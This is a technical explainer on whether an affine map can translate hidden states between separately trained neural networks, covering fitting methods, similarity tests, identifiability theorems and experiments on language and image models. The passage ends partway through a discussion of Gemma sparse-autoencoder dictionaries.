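# Affine translation between the hidden states of independently trained models: when it works and where it fails

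## What an affine map between two models is, and how one is fitted and tested

A neural network turns each input into a series of vectors, or lists of numbers, and two networks trained separately will produce different vectors for the same sentence or photograph. Affine translation is an attempt to convert one network's vectors into the other's using one matrix and one added vector, the same for every input. If it works, an engineer can attach a component made for one model to another without retraining either. It also bears on whether networks that share no parameters organise information in the same way. Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, calls the reuse of vectors across networks "latent communication" and reports it for images, text, audio and graphs. Whether an affine map is enough varies widely between pairs of models, and the answer depends to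 a surprising degree on how the map is tested.

### Hidden states and their coordinates

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives, partly by mixing information between tokens, and adds that update to them. After the last layer, a matrix called the output head converts each vector into a score for every possible next token. A hidden state is the vector for a token after a given layer. Image models also have hidden states, which represent patches of a picture or the whole picture.

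The individual entries of a hidden state need not mean anything. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this in *SliceGPT* for transformers that use RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its length between blocks. Their construction uses any orthogonal matrix Q, which only rotates or reflects vectors. Multiplying the table of token vectors by Q rotates the initial hidden states, and RMSNorm preserves the rotation because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. Multiplying the matrix at each block's input by the inverse of Q lets the block work on the same numbers as before, and multiplying the matrix at its output by Q rotates its update to match the hidden states. The output head then undoes the rotation. The new model makes the same predictions as the old one for every text, but all its hidden states are different. Many transformers use LayerNorm, a slightly more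 complicated normalisation, but Ashkboos and colleagues show that folding its extra operations into the neighbouring matrices reduces it to the RMSNorm case.

The theorem held when tested on a real model. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation to a trained transformer with 200 million parameters and hidden states of 1,280 entries. The test loss changed very little, much less than it does when the same model is retrained from a different random start.

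Training does little to settle the orientation either. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, ordinary gradient descent is as likely to produce a solution as any rotated version of it. However, Elhage and colleagues found that a few dozen of the 1,280 coordinates have extreme values, which should not happen if all directions were equal. They suspect the cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its steps separately for each coordinate. But a model trained with a random rotation built in reached essentially the same loss, so the preference looks like a side effect. Even if two models both favour their axes, they need not put the same information on the same axis.

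Raw hidden states from different models are not directly comparable. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, gave translated sentences to pairs of small language models, each trained on a single language. For each vector from the source model, they found the nearest vector from the target model. Without any conversion, the nearest vector belonged to the right sentence 0.2% of the time.

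This shows that every model has infinitely many rotated equivalents, but not that two independently trained models are related by a rotation. Whether models trained from different random starts or on different data are even approximately equivalent in this way is mostly an empirical question, although theorems on linear identifiability guarantee a linear relation under certain conditions.

### The affine hypothesis and the ladder of maps

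Write h_S(x) for the source model's hidden state on input x, and h_T(x) for the target model's. The affine hypothesis is

h_T(x) ≈ W h_S(x) + b for all inputs x of a given kind,

where W is one fixed matrix and b one fixed vector. The word "fixed" carries the content. If W could change with x, some W would always do the job and the hypothesis would be empty. The "kind" of input matters as well: a map that holds for English news sentences may fail for computer code. W has as many rows as the target's hidden states have entries and as many columns as the source's, so nothing in the formula requires models of equal width.

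Researchers also try maps that are less or more flexible than this one. The last column below gives the number of parameters to fit when both models have hidden states of 1,280 entries.

| Map | Form | What it keeps | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Q h | all distances, and all angles measured from the origin | 818,560 |
| Orthogonal with scale and offset | s Q h + b | shapes: every distance changes by the same factor s | 819,841 |
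| General affine | W h + b | straight lines, parallels, averages | 1,639,680 |
| Network with one hidden layer of width 1,280 | W₂ ReLU(W₁ h + b₁) + b₂ | none of these in general | 3,279,360 |

The linear classes of map follow the hierarchy of transformations in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), which notes that affine maps in general preserve neither angles nor distances. They do preserve linear readability. If a property of the input can be read from the target model as a linear score, u·h_T + c, then under the affine hypothesis h_T = W h_S + b, that score equals (Wᵀu)·h_S + u·b + c, which is linear in the source model's hidden state. So if the hypothesis held exactly, every property that is linearly readable in the target would also be linearly readable in the source. This is not guaranteed when a one-hidden-layer network replaces W.

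Researchers disagree about how much freedom the map should have. Klabunde and colleagues report one argument for treating two representations as equivalent if an invertible matrix connects them, since the next layer could absorb the inverse. Kornblith and colleagues object that training is sensitive to such stretching, and that the same directions are large in networks trained from different initializations. Their point seems right for transformers, because RMSNorm commutes with rotations but not with a general matrix. This makes an orthogonal map the natural first guess. The improvement from a general affine map on held-out data then measures how differently the two models stretch their spaces.

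Fitting a map requires anchors, which are inputs given to both models or matching pairs such as a sentence and its translation. The source vectors of the n anchors form the rows of a matrix X, and the target vectors form the rows of Y, with the mean of each column subtracted in both matrices. Because the vectors are rows, the map multiplies them on the right, so the goal is to find M = Wᵀ such that XM is close to Y.

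Finding the best orthogonal M is the Procrustes problem. The squared error ‖XM − Y‖² (the sum of all squared entries) equals ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(MᵀXᵀY), where tr is the sum of the diagonal. The first two terms do not depend on M, so the task is to make the trace as large as possible. Compute the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, in which U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries. The trace becomes tr(Σ VᵀMᵀU). The product VᵀMᵀU is itself orthogonal, so no entry on its diagonal exceeds 1, and the trace can be no larger than the sum of the entries of Σ. It reaches that limit when the product is the identity, which gives

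M = UVᵀ.

If the map also includes a scale, the best value is s = tr(Σ)/‖X‖². The offset is the target mean minus the rotated and scaled source mean. An orthogonal map needs spaces of equal dimension. When the dimensions differ, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues pad the shorter vectors with zeros in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023).

For the general affine map the usual tool is ridge regression, which minimises ‖XM − Y‖² + λ‖M‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

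M = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, with b = ȳ − Mᵀx̄,

where x̄ and ȳ are the two means and I is the identity matrix. As λ shrinks to zero this becomes ordinary least squares. The penalty earns its place because hidden states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Along a direction in which X has singular value σ, least squares multiplies by 1/σ, so that a nearly flat direction blows up whatever noise it contains; ridge regression multiplies by σ/(σ² + λ), which stays small. One chooses λ on data kept apart from the anchors. Zhou and colleagues searched values from 0.01 to 10,000.

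The one-hidden-layer network has no closed form, and one trains it by gradient descent like any other network.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the hidden states of both models have just two entries, and that three anchors have given the following pairs.

| Source | Target |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) |

The first pair gives b = (1, 1), since W times zero is zero. The second pair's source vector is one step further along the first axis than the first pair's, and its target differs by (1, 0), so the first column of W is (1, 0). In the same way, the third pair gives (0, 2) as the second column. So W = diag(1, 2), and the map keeps the first coordinate, doubles the second, and then adds (1, 1).

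No rotation can do this, because rotations preserve distances and this map must change two distances of 1 into distances of 1 and 2. The Procrustes formula gives a rotation of about 9.5 degrees. With an offset, this rotation accounts for 82% of the variance of the three target points. Adding a scale factor of about 1.52 raises this to 92.5%, and the affine map reaches 100%.

An exact fit to these three anchors is no evidence that the models are related by an affine map, because W and b contain six unknown numbers and three anchors supply six equations. Had the third target been (−7, 40), a different W would have fitted exactly too. In two dimensions, an affine map can carry any three anchors in general position (here, not all on one line) exactly onto any three targets. The same holds for 1,281 anchors in the 1,280-dimensional space of the model that Elhage and colleagues rotated, even if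 the targets are random numbers.

Only a point that was not used in the fitting can test the hypothesis. Suppose both models receive a fourth input, whose source vector is (1, 1). The affine map predicts (1, 1) + (1, 2) = (2, 3), and the scaled rotation predicts (2.5, 2.5). If the target model's actual vector is (2, 3), the affine map has passed a test that it could have failed. If the vector is (3, 4), the affine prediction is off by one unit in each coordinate. This error could be noise, or the true relation might contain an extra term, the product of the two source coordinates, added to both target coordinates. That product is zero at all three anchors, so they could not have revealed it. Distinguishing noise from a systematic nonlinearity takes many held-out points, and because the hypothesis is only that the map holds approximately, one also needs a measure of how much error is acceptable.

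### Tests of a map, from weak to strict

The weakest test in common use does not involve a map. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, asks whether two models agree about which inputs resemble which. With centred X and Y as above, the table XXᵀ holds the dot product of the source vectors for every pair of inputs, and YYᵀ does the same for the target. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, each read as one long vector, and Kornblith and colleagues give it in the form

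CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA runs from 0 to 1. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either space leaves it unchanged, but a general linear map changes it. In the worked example, CKA for the three anchors is 0.91 even though the affine relation is exact.

CKA is good at recognising corresponding layers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks of identical design from different random starts and tested whether each layer's best match in another network was the layer at the same depth. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, against 45.4% for a score based on linear regression. But rotating the vectors doesn't change CKA, so it cannot distinguish a translated vector from an untranslated one. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, CKA was 0.713 both before and after the best rotation, while the share of sentences matched to their partners rose from 0.2% to 88.7%. CKA can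 also be fragile. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove that moving a single point far enough away drives CKA between two otherwise identical sets of vectors close to zero when the sets are large. They also show that moving a group of points along a classifier's boundary can lower CKA sharply even though the same classifier still separates the groups with the same margin. CKA also tends to be too high for wide models.

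Held-out R² does test a particular map. Fit W and b on the anchors, predict the target vectors ŷ of other inputs, and compute

R² = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²,

with both sums over the held-out inputs and ȳ their mean target vector. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the mean every time, and a bad map can score below zero. The same formula computed on the anchors themselves deserves no trust when anchors are scarce. Kornblith and colleagues prove a general version of the point: once the hidden states have at least as many entries as there are inputs, any score that ignores invertible linear maps of a representation gives every full-rank representation the same value, whatever the network has learned.

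Retrieval accuracy is the fraction of translated source vectors whose nearest neighbour among the target model's vectors, usually by angle, comes from the same input. High accuracy is often hard to achieve because the translation error has to be smaller than the gap between one input and the next most similar one. Accuracy also depends on the number of candidates searched, so a figure reported without that number is hard to interpret. When Zhou and colleagues searched only the test sentences, roughly a thousand of them, the rotation's accuracy was 88.7%. Adding the sentences used for fitting made the pool about five times larger, and accuracy fell to 77.5%.

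Another test is whether a component built for the target model works on translated vectors. Maiorca and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the vectors of one pretrained network, froze them, and applied them to vectors translated from another, averaging the results over many pairs of networks. They also reported how the classifiers scored on their own network's vectors (a ceiling) and on untranslated vectors (a floor), which readers need to interpret the scores on translated vectors.

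| Task | Own vectors | Untranslated | Affine | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of image) | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of image) | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| TREC (types of question) | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The image results are impressive, given that the orthogonal map is computed from a formula without training on the task. The film-review row shows why the ceiling and floor matter. Its score of 0.59 is nearly as good as the original, but the original is barely better than chance, so the map could lose little accuracy. A ten-class classifier also uses at most ten of the space's hundreds of directions, so a map could get all the others wrong and still score perfectly.

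Running the target model on translated states uses many more directions. The general technique is stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced for image networks in 2015. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal and Nakkiran, 2021) describes it as joining the bottom layers of one frozen model to the top layers of another with a simple trainable layer in between. Researchers then compare the joined model's performance with the target model's. They can also replace only a few of a language model's hidden states. For example, Zhou and colleagues rotated the English model's states for one country's name, substituted them for the German model's states for another country's name, and checked whether the German model's preferred capital changed to match.

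Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, distinguish two ways to fit the map. Direct matching fits the target vectors by least squares, as above, while task-loss matching adjusts the map until the joined network performs well on its task. Only direct matching tests the affine hypothesis as stated. A map trained on the task can succeed by producing vectors unlike any the target model normally holds, as Balogh and Jelasity (2024) argue in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, and as Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had suspected in *Model Stitching*. In the experiments of Csiszárik and colleagues, task-loss matching could nearly always join image networks of the same design but different random starts, with at least 80% of the target's accuracy in the worst case. Direct matching did fairly well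 at many layers but collapsed at several others.

### Why the tests disagree

Each of these tests weighs errors differently, so the later ones are not simply harder versions of the earlier ones.

An affine map can fit better than a rotation between the same two models and still translate worse. Across their 36 language pairs, Zhou and colleagues found that the affine map had a lower mean squared error (0.439 against 0.689), but the rotation had higher retrieval accuracy (88.7% against 81.4%) and also did better when they ran the target model on translated states. They hypothesize that least squares stretches and squeezes axes when doing so reduces the average error, which distorts the angles that retrieval by direction relies on. This is plausible, because where least squares cannot predict a component of the target vector well, it shrinks the prediction towards the mean, which reduces the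 average error but moves the predictions for different inputs closer together.

Similarly, R² and CKA give most weight to the directions in which hidden states vary most, but the later layers may depend heavily on a direction that varies little. Csiszárik and colleagues tested for this by restricting the map to a few dimensions. Choosing the dimensions by explained variance gave clearly worse joined networks than choosing them by task performance. Small errors in directions the later layers depend on would also explain why direct matching collapsed at some layers, even though the least-squares map is by construction the linear map whose outputs are closest to the target vectors.

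The same group tracked R² and CKA while training a joined network, starting from the least-squares map. Performance improved as both scores fell. R² could only fall, since training started from its best possible value, but the improvement shows that squared error has little to do with a network's decision boundaries. In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself, starting from the identity map, and trained the map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA dropped below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. By comparison, CKA averaged 0.92 between different networks of that family joined by a trained map.

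## What theory guarantees about linear relations between models

If two language models always assign the same probabilities to the next token, then under a mild condition a linear map exactly relates their last hidden states. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved this for a broad family of models in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, and it is one of the main theoretical reasons to expect affine translation to work. However, independently trained models never agree perfectly, and the guarantee is much weaker when their probabilities are only close.

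### Identical predictions imply a linear relation

The theorem covers any model that scores each possible output by a dot product. Let f(x) be the last hidden state for input x (strictly, the vector that the output head multiplies), and let g(y) be the row of the output head that belongs to token y. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the token's score, or logit. The model turns logits into probabilities by

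p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT have this form, and so do many image classifiers, with classes in place of tokens. It doesn't matter how the network computes f(x), so the two models may differ in depth and architecture.

Suppose that a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every x and y, and that both models have hidden states with M entries. The proof takes four steps.

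1. Pick a reference token y₀ and another token yᵢ. Dividing p(yᵢ | x) by p(y₀ | x) cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves f(x)·(g(yᵢ) − g(y₀)). Because the probabilities are equal, this equals f′(x)·(g′(yᵢ) − g′(y₀)).
2. Repeat this for M different tokens yᵢ. Make the M difference vectors g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) the columns of a square matrix L, and build L′ from the second model in the same way. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
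3. If L is invertible, then f(x) = A f′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. No x appears in A, so the same matrix works for every input.
4. If the vectors f(x) span all M dimensions, A must be invertible, because a matrix that flattened some direction could not produce them all.

Steps 3 and 4 rely on what Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition, which requires the differences between output vectors to span the whole space and, in step 4, the hidden states to span it too. For the differences to span the space, there must be at least M + 1 tokens. GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and hidden states of roughly a thousand entries. A ten-class image classifier with 512-entry hidden states cannot meet it. Roeder and colleagues argue that, given enough tokens, randomly initialised networks satisfy the diversity condition with probability one.

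The matrix A depends only on the two output heads, so in this ideal case one could compute the translation without any anchors. The translation has no offset, because adding a fixed vector c to every hidden state would change each token's logit by a different amount, c·g(y). If the output head also adds a bias to each logit, treating the bias as an extra entry of g(y) and appending a constant 1 to the hidden state makes the theorem yield an affine map. The proof doesn't require A to be a rotation, so A may stretch some directions far more than others.

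Roeder and colleagues also trained a small word-prediction model twice, using two-dimensional hidden states so they could plot them. The two sets of points looked different but nearly coincided after a fitted linear map. In further experiments, the match improved with more data, larger networks and longer training.

### Where the theorem stops

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, dropped both the diversity condition and the requirement that the two models' hidden states have equal length. Without diversity, part of the hidden state may have no effect on the predictions. Suppose hidden states have three entries and every token's output vector has the same third entry. The third entry of the hidden state then adds the same amount to every logit, which cancels in the probabilities. That entry could be any function of the input, however nonlinear, and a second model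 with the same predictions could omit it. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make identical predictions exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their hidden states that affect the probabilities, and a matching one relates their output vectors. They call the dimension of this part the model's effective complexity.

Some linear properties therefore hold in all models with the same predictions or in none. For example, in some models, a linear probe on a text's hidden state gives the probability that the model would answer "yes" if the question "Is the text written in English?" followed the text. Marconato and colleagues show that if one model has such a probe, every model with the same predictions has one too, as long as the probe relies only on the part of the hidden state that affects the output.

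Models with identical predictions must have equal effective complexity. So if a small and a large language model both satisfy the diversity condition, their predictions cannot be identical, and the theorem cannot apply to them.

Models with different vocabularies don't have a common set of outputs to compare. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a linear relation may still hold for the shared tokens, but they haven't proved it. Differences in training data matter only if they change the predictions. A model trained on news and one trained on computer code predict differently, so the premise that both models make the same predictions fails. It also fails for models trained on the same data, because no model of this form can match the true distribution exactly. The formula above gives every token a positive probability, while some continuations never occur in real text. The proof applies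 only to the last hidden state, since earlier ones affect the logits through further nonlinear layers.

### Nearly identical predictions guarantee much less

The usual measure of the difference between two sets of predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input it is

KL = Σ p(y | x) log( p(y | x) / p′(y | x) ),

summed over all tokens y, and one then averages over inputs. It is zero only when the predictions are identical. Ordinary training minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model, up to a constant. Each term has weight p(y | x), so a huge disagreement about very improbable tokens costs almost nothing.

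*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs two models whose output distributions can be made arbitrarily close without bringing their hidden states any closer to a linear relation. In the first model, all output vectors have the same length ρ, and each hidden state points most nearly along the output vector of one token, which makes that token the most likely. The second model swaps the output vectors of some tokens and moves the hidden states so that each keeps its length and its angle to the output vector of its most likely token. As ρ grows, both models give that token a probability close to 1, so the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero. The hidden states don't depend on ρ, so the relation between them doesn't change.

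A small example has four tokens, with the output vectors of C and D swapped in the second model.

| Token | Output vector in model 1 | Output vector in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (ρ, 0) | (ρ, 0) |
| B | (0, ρ) | (0, ρ) |
| C | (−ρ, 0) | (0, −ρ) |
| D | (0, −ρ) | (−ρ, 0) |

There are also four inputs, a, b, c and d, and the hidden state for each is the output vector of the matching token, scaled down to length 1. Inputs a and b have the same hidden states in both models, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The identity is the only linear map that keeps both points fixed, and it fails for c, which is at (−1, 0) in model 1 and (0, −1) in model 2. Adding an offset doesn't help, because affine maps preserve midpoints, and the midpoint of a and c is also the midpoint of b and d in model 1 but not in model 2. The best affine map from model 1 to model 2 sends a and b to the same point, (0.5, 0.5), and c and d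 to (−0.5, −0.5).

| ρ | Probability of the likeliest token | KL divergence | R² of the best affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9998 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.00007 | 0.5 |

At ρ = 12 the models still disagree strongly about the relative probabilities of unlikely tokens. On input a, token D is about 163,000 times as probable as C in model 1, and the ratio is reversed in model 2. But both tokens have probabilities below one in 100,000, so the disagreement makes little difference to the models' overall output distributions.

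In the full construction, some inputs have hidden states that are arbitrarily close together in one model and far apart in the other. No continuous map can relate these exactly, so replacing the affine map with a small neural network would not help. Nielsen and colleagues also simulated such pairs of models and measured their mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when an invertible linear map relates two sets of vectors and near 0 when they have no linear relation. Raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation never rose above 0.001.

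If every input in the data has a single correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero training loss even if no linear map relates their hidden states. Text is a less extreme case because several continuations are often plausible, but most of the vocabulary still has negligible probability at any given position.

The same group found a similar swap in trained image classifiers. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with a two-dimensional last hidden state. Each class formed a cluster, and the trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run but between the cars and the horses in another. The two models had nearly equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This shows that swapping can happen in real training, but it is weak evidence about models with nearly identical predictions, because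 the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1. Two dimensions also limit how many neighbours a cluster can have, whereas in a thousand dimensions the trucks could be close to the cars, the ships and the horses at the same time.

### Distances that do bound the difference

KL fails because it gives too little weight to improbable tokens, so Nielsen and colleagues construct a distance from log-probabilities that gives them as much weight as the others. For each label, they divide the log-probability by a measure of how much it varies across inputs relative to a reference label. They then take the difference between the two models and compute its standard deviation over inputs. They repeat this with the roles of inputs and labels exchanged, and the distance is essentially the largest value found. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the hidden states is at most 2Mε, on a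 scale from 0 to 1 that ignores linear changes of coordinates.

In practice this bound is very loose. It is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.0004 for hidden states with 1,280 entries. Even with two entries the limit is only 0.25, whereas the two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart.

The distance was still informative well outside that range. The group trained small networks to classify points in a plane, with 20 random starts for each network size, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. The hidden state they compared always had two entries, but the layers before it ranged from 16 to 256 units wide. Wider networks were closer to one another by this distance, with less variation between pairs, and their hidden states were more alike. This agrees with what Roeder and colleagues saw in larger networks. The result suggests that training tends to find similar solutions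 even where the loss permits very different ones, although a toy problem can't show how far this extends.

A simpler distance appears in a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. They subtract the mean logit from each model's logits and take the root-mean-square distance between the two resulting vectors over all inputs. In the example above this logit distance is √2 ρ, so it rises from 4.2 to 17 as the KL divergence vanishes. They prove that

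mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ),

where d is the logit distance and μ is the M-th largest eigenvalue of the logits' covariance matrix. Since the logits vary in at most M directions, μ is their variance along the weakest of these. A model that barely uses one of its directions therefore gets a poor guarantee.

If no probability falls below some floor τ, KL does control the logit distance d, but only through the inequality d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor at least 23 million. The follow-up also shows that this dependence on τ is nearly the best possible, so a better proof could not tighten the bound much.

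The choice of distance strongly affects distillation, which trains a student model to copy a teacher's predictions. The 2026 experiments used images of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 labelled attributes such as crest colour. The teacher learned both classes and attributes, but the students saw only its class predictions.

| Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
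|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The KL student classifies birds slightly better than its teacher, but its attribute score is close to the 0.03 expected from guessing. This result is stronger evidence than the CIFAR-10 pair because the classifiers are accurate and the hidden states have ten entries. The other student has an average correlation of 0.99 with the teacher but still loses 17 points of attribute accuracy, so a high average correlation doesn't guarantee that attribute information is preserved. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested language models this way. They note that other researchers have found linear similarity after ordinary training, and suggest that the early phase of learning may be responsible.

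### What an approximate affine map guarantees

One can also ask the reverse question: if an affine map nearly matches two models' hidden states, how similarly must they behave? Chan, Svete, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders*, answer it for encoders, which turn a whole text into one vector. They define the distance from a source to a target encoder as the largest error on any text under the best affine map,

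d(S → T) = inf over W, b of sup over x of ‖h_T(x) − W h_S(x) − b‖.

The earlier argument about linear readability also applies to approximate maps. If a linear classifier on the target computes the scores V h_T(x) + c, applying it to translated vectors gives a linear classifier on the source. Its scores differ from the original ones by at most ‖V‖ d, where ‖V‖ is the largest factor by which V can stretch a vector. Converting scores to probabilities multiplies this difference by at most a constant. So for any linear classifier on the target, there is one on the source that does almost as well on every text. The guarantee is weak for classifiers with large weights, which magnify small errors. It also depends on d, the worst error over all texts, which a high R² doesn't limit.

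This distance is not symmetric. If the target is a copy of the source with one coordinate erased, an affine map can take the source to the target exactly, but no affine map in the other direction can restore the missing coordinate. Chan and colleagues prove that the distance can be zero only if the target's hidden states span no more dimensions than the source's.

They looked for the asymmetry in 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starts, and in two related encoders, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. Some encoders were consistently easier to map to, whatever the source. On three language-understanding tasks, the hidden states of easier targets tended to span fewer dimensions, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.61. Scale could also contribute, because halving the length of the target's vectors halves the distance. An encoder with short vectors is therefore an easy target unless one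 first brings all encoders to a common scale.

The affine distance also predicted differences in how well classifiers on one encoder could reproduce those on another. Across four tasks and two ways of measuring the difference, the Pearson correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.79. Rank correlations were lower, between 0.08 and 0.62, so a few extreme pairs may account for part of the trend. CKA predicted these differences less well overall.

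### Layers before the last

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to hidden states from the middle of a network, which most practical uses of affine translation involve. Suppose two networks produce the same outputs, and the layers after the chosen hidden state preserve distances exactly. The distance between two inputs' hidden states then equals the distance between their outputs, so it is the same in both networks. Sets of points with equal pairwise distances can differ only by a rotation or reflection and a shift, so an orthogonal map with an offset relates the two networks' hidden states. This conclusion is stronger than that of the last-layer theorem, which gives only a general linear map.

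If the later layers distort local distances by a factor of up to 1 + L, the relation holds with an error of √(2L + L²) times constants that don't depend on the model. The square root grows quickly from zero, reaching 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for 10%. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distortion is hard to measure, but note that several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. But the later layers of a classifier have to draw together images of the same class and separate similar images of different classes, so a small L seems unlikely when many layers remain before the output.

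Engineers most want to connect models of different sizes, trained on different data and often with different vocabularies. Theory offers little for these pairs, apart from a separate theorem about contrastive image-text models. Predicting whether an affine map will work for them would require knowing which network training finds, among the many with nearly equal loss, so for now it has to be tested by experiment.

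## Small and large models of one family

Developers often release a language model in several sizes. Google's Gemma 2, for example, comes with about 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. The sizes usually share much of their training data and a tokenizer, so a text becomes the same sequence of tokens in each model, and their hidden states can be matched token by token. This makes them the easiest case for affine translation between models of different widths, but the theorem about identical predictions doesn't cover them.

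### The Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that such models are nevertheless affinely related. Their hypothesis has two conditions: the models must have the same tokenizer and the same training data. The affine hypothesis should then hold for some layer of each model, with a matrix A and an offset p:

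h_T(x) ≈ A h_S(x) + p

for every input x of the kind that the training data covers. They deliberately leave "approximately" undefined, so no particular size of error would refute the hypothesis.

Their argument starts from the idea that a hidden state is a sum of feature vectors. A feature is a property of the input, such as "in French" or "about dogs", and it has a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the input. Suppose there is one universal list of features, and each is a vector with D entries, where D is larger than the width of either model. Let the rows of a matrix F be these vectors, and let c(x) be the list of their strengths on input x, most of them zero. The active features add up to u(x) = Fᵀc(x). Each model has room only for a compressed version of this sum:

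h_S = P_Sᵀu + b_S and h_T = P_Tᵀu + b_T,

where P_Sᵀ and P_Tᵀ are fixed matrices that reduce D entries to the width of the model. To translate, one undoes the source model's compression and applies the target model's. The pseudoinverse, written ⁺, is the nearest thing to an inverse that such a matrix has, and it gives

A = P_Tᵀ(P_Sᵀ)⁺, with p = b_T − A b_S.

This formula is exact only if the source model's compression loses nothing that the target model keeps. Substituting h_S into the formula gives P_Tᵀ(P_Sᵀ)⁺P_Sᵀu + b_T. This differs from h_T because the factor (P_Sᵀ)⁺P_Sᵀ is not the identity and removes the part of u that was lost in the source model's compression.

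For example, suppose the universal features are cats, dogs and wolves, and the large model has a separate axis for each. The small model's hidden state has only two entries, one for cats and one shared by dogs and wolves. In the small model, a text about dogs and a text about wolves both have the state (0, 1), which the formula translates to (0, ½, ½). The large model's actual states are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and no map, affine or not, could recover both from (0, 1). In the other direction, adding the large model's second and third entries gives the small model's state exactly. So if small models mostly lose distinctions that large models keep, translation should work better from large to small.

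The derivation also assumes, as Bello and colleagues state, that both models activate the same features with the same strength on every input. This is a demanding assumption. A larger model may activate a sarcasm feature on an input where a smaller one doesn't. Differences in strength alone are enough to break the affine relation when there are more features than dimensions. For example, suppose three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in both models, but the target model activates the third twice as strongly. A linear map that gets the first two right must send (1, 1) to itself, but the target's state for the third feature is (2, 2).

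### Feature dictionaries and steering vectors in Gemma

Bello and colleagues first tested the idea of shared features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, each meant to represent one feature. Its encoder computes the strengths of the vectors, and its decoder matrix is the dictionary. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released such autoencoders for Gemma 2. If two dictionaries are compressions of the same list of features, a linear map should turn one into the other. Bello and colleagues fitted the best map from a 9B dictionary (16,384 vectors with 3,584 entries) to a 2B dictionary (16,384 vectors with 2,304 entries). The remaining error had a norm of about 114, far less than for random matrices of the same shapes, and they call this strong evidence.

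However, two unrelated dictionaries would give almost the same error. Lieberum and colleagues scaled every dictionary vector to length 1, so the whole 2B dictionary has norm √16,384 = 128. A least-squares fit of 16,384 rows with 3,584 columns explains about 22% of the squared norm by chance, which leaves an error of 128 × √0.78 ≈ 113. The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger. If the entries were standard normal, the expected error would be about 5,400.

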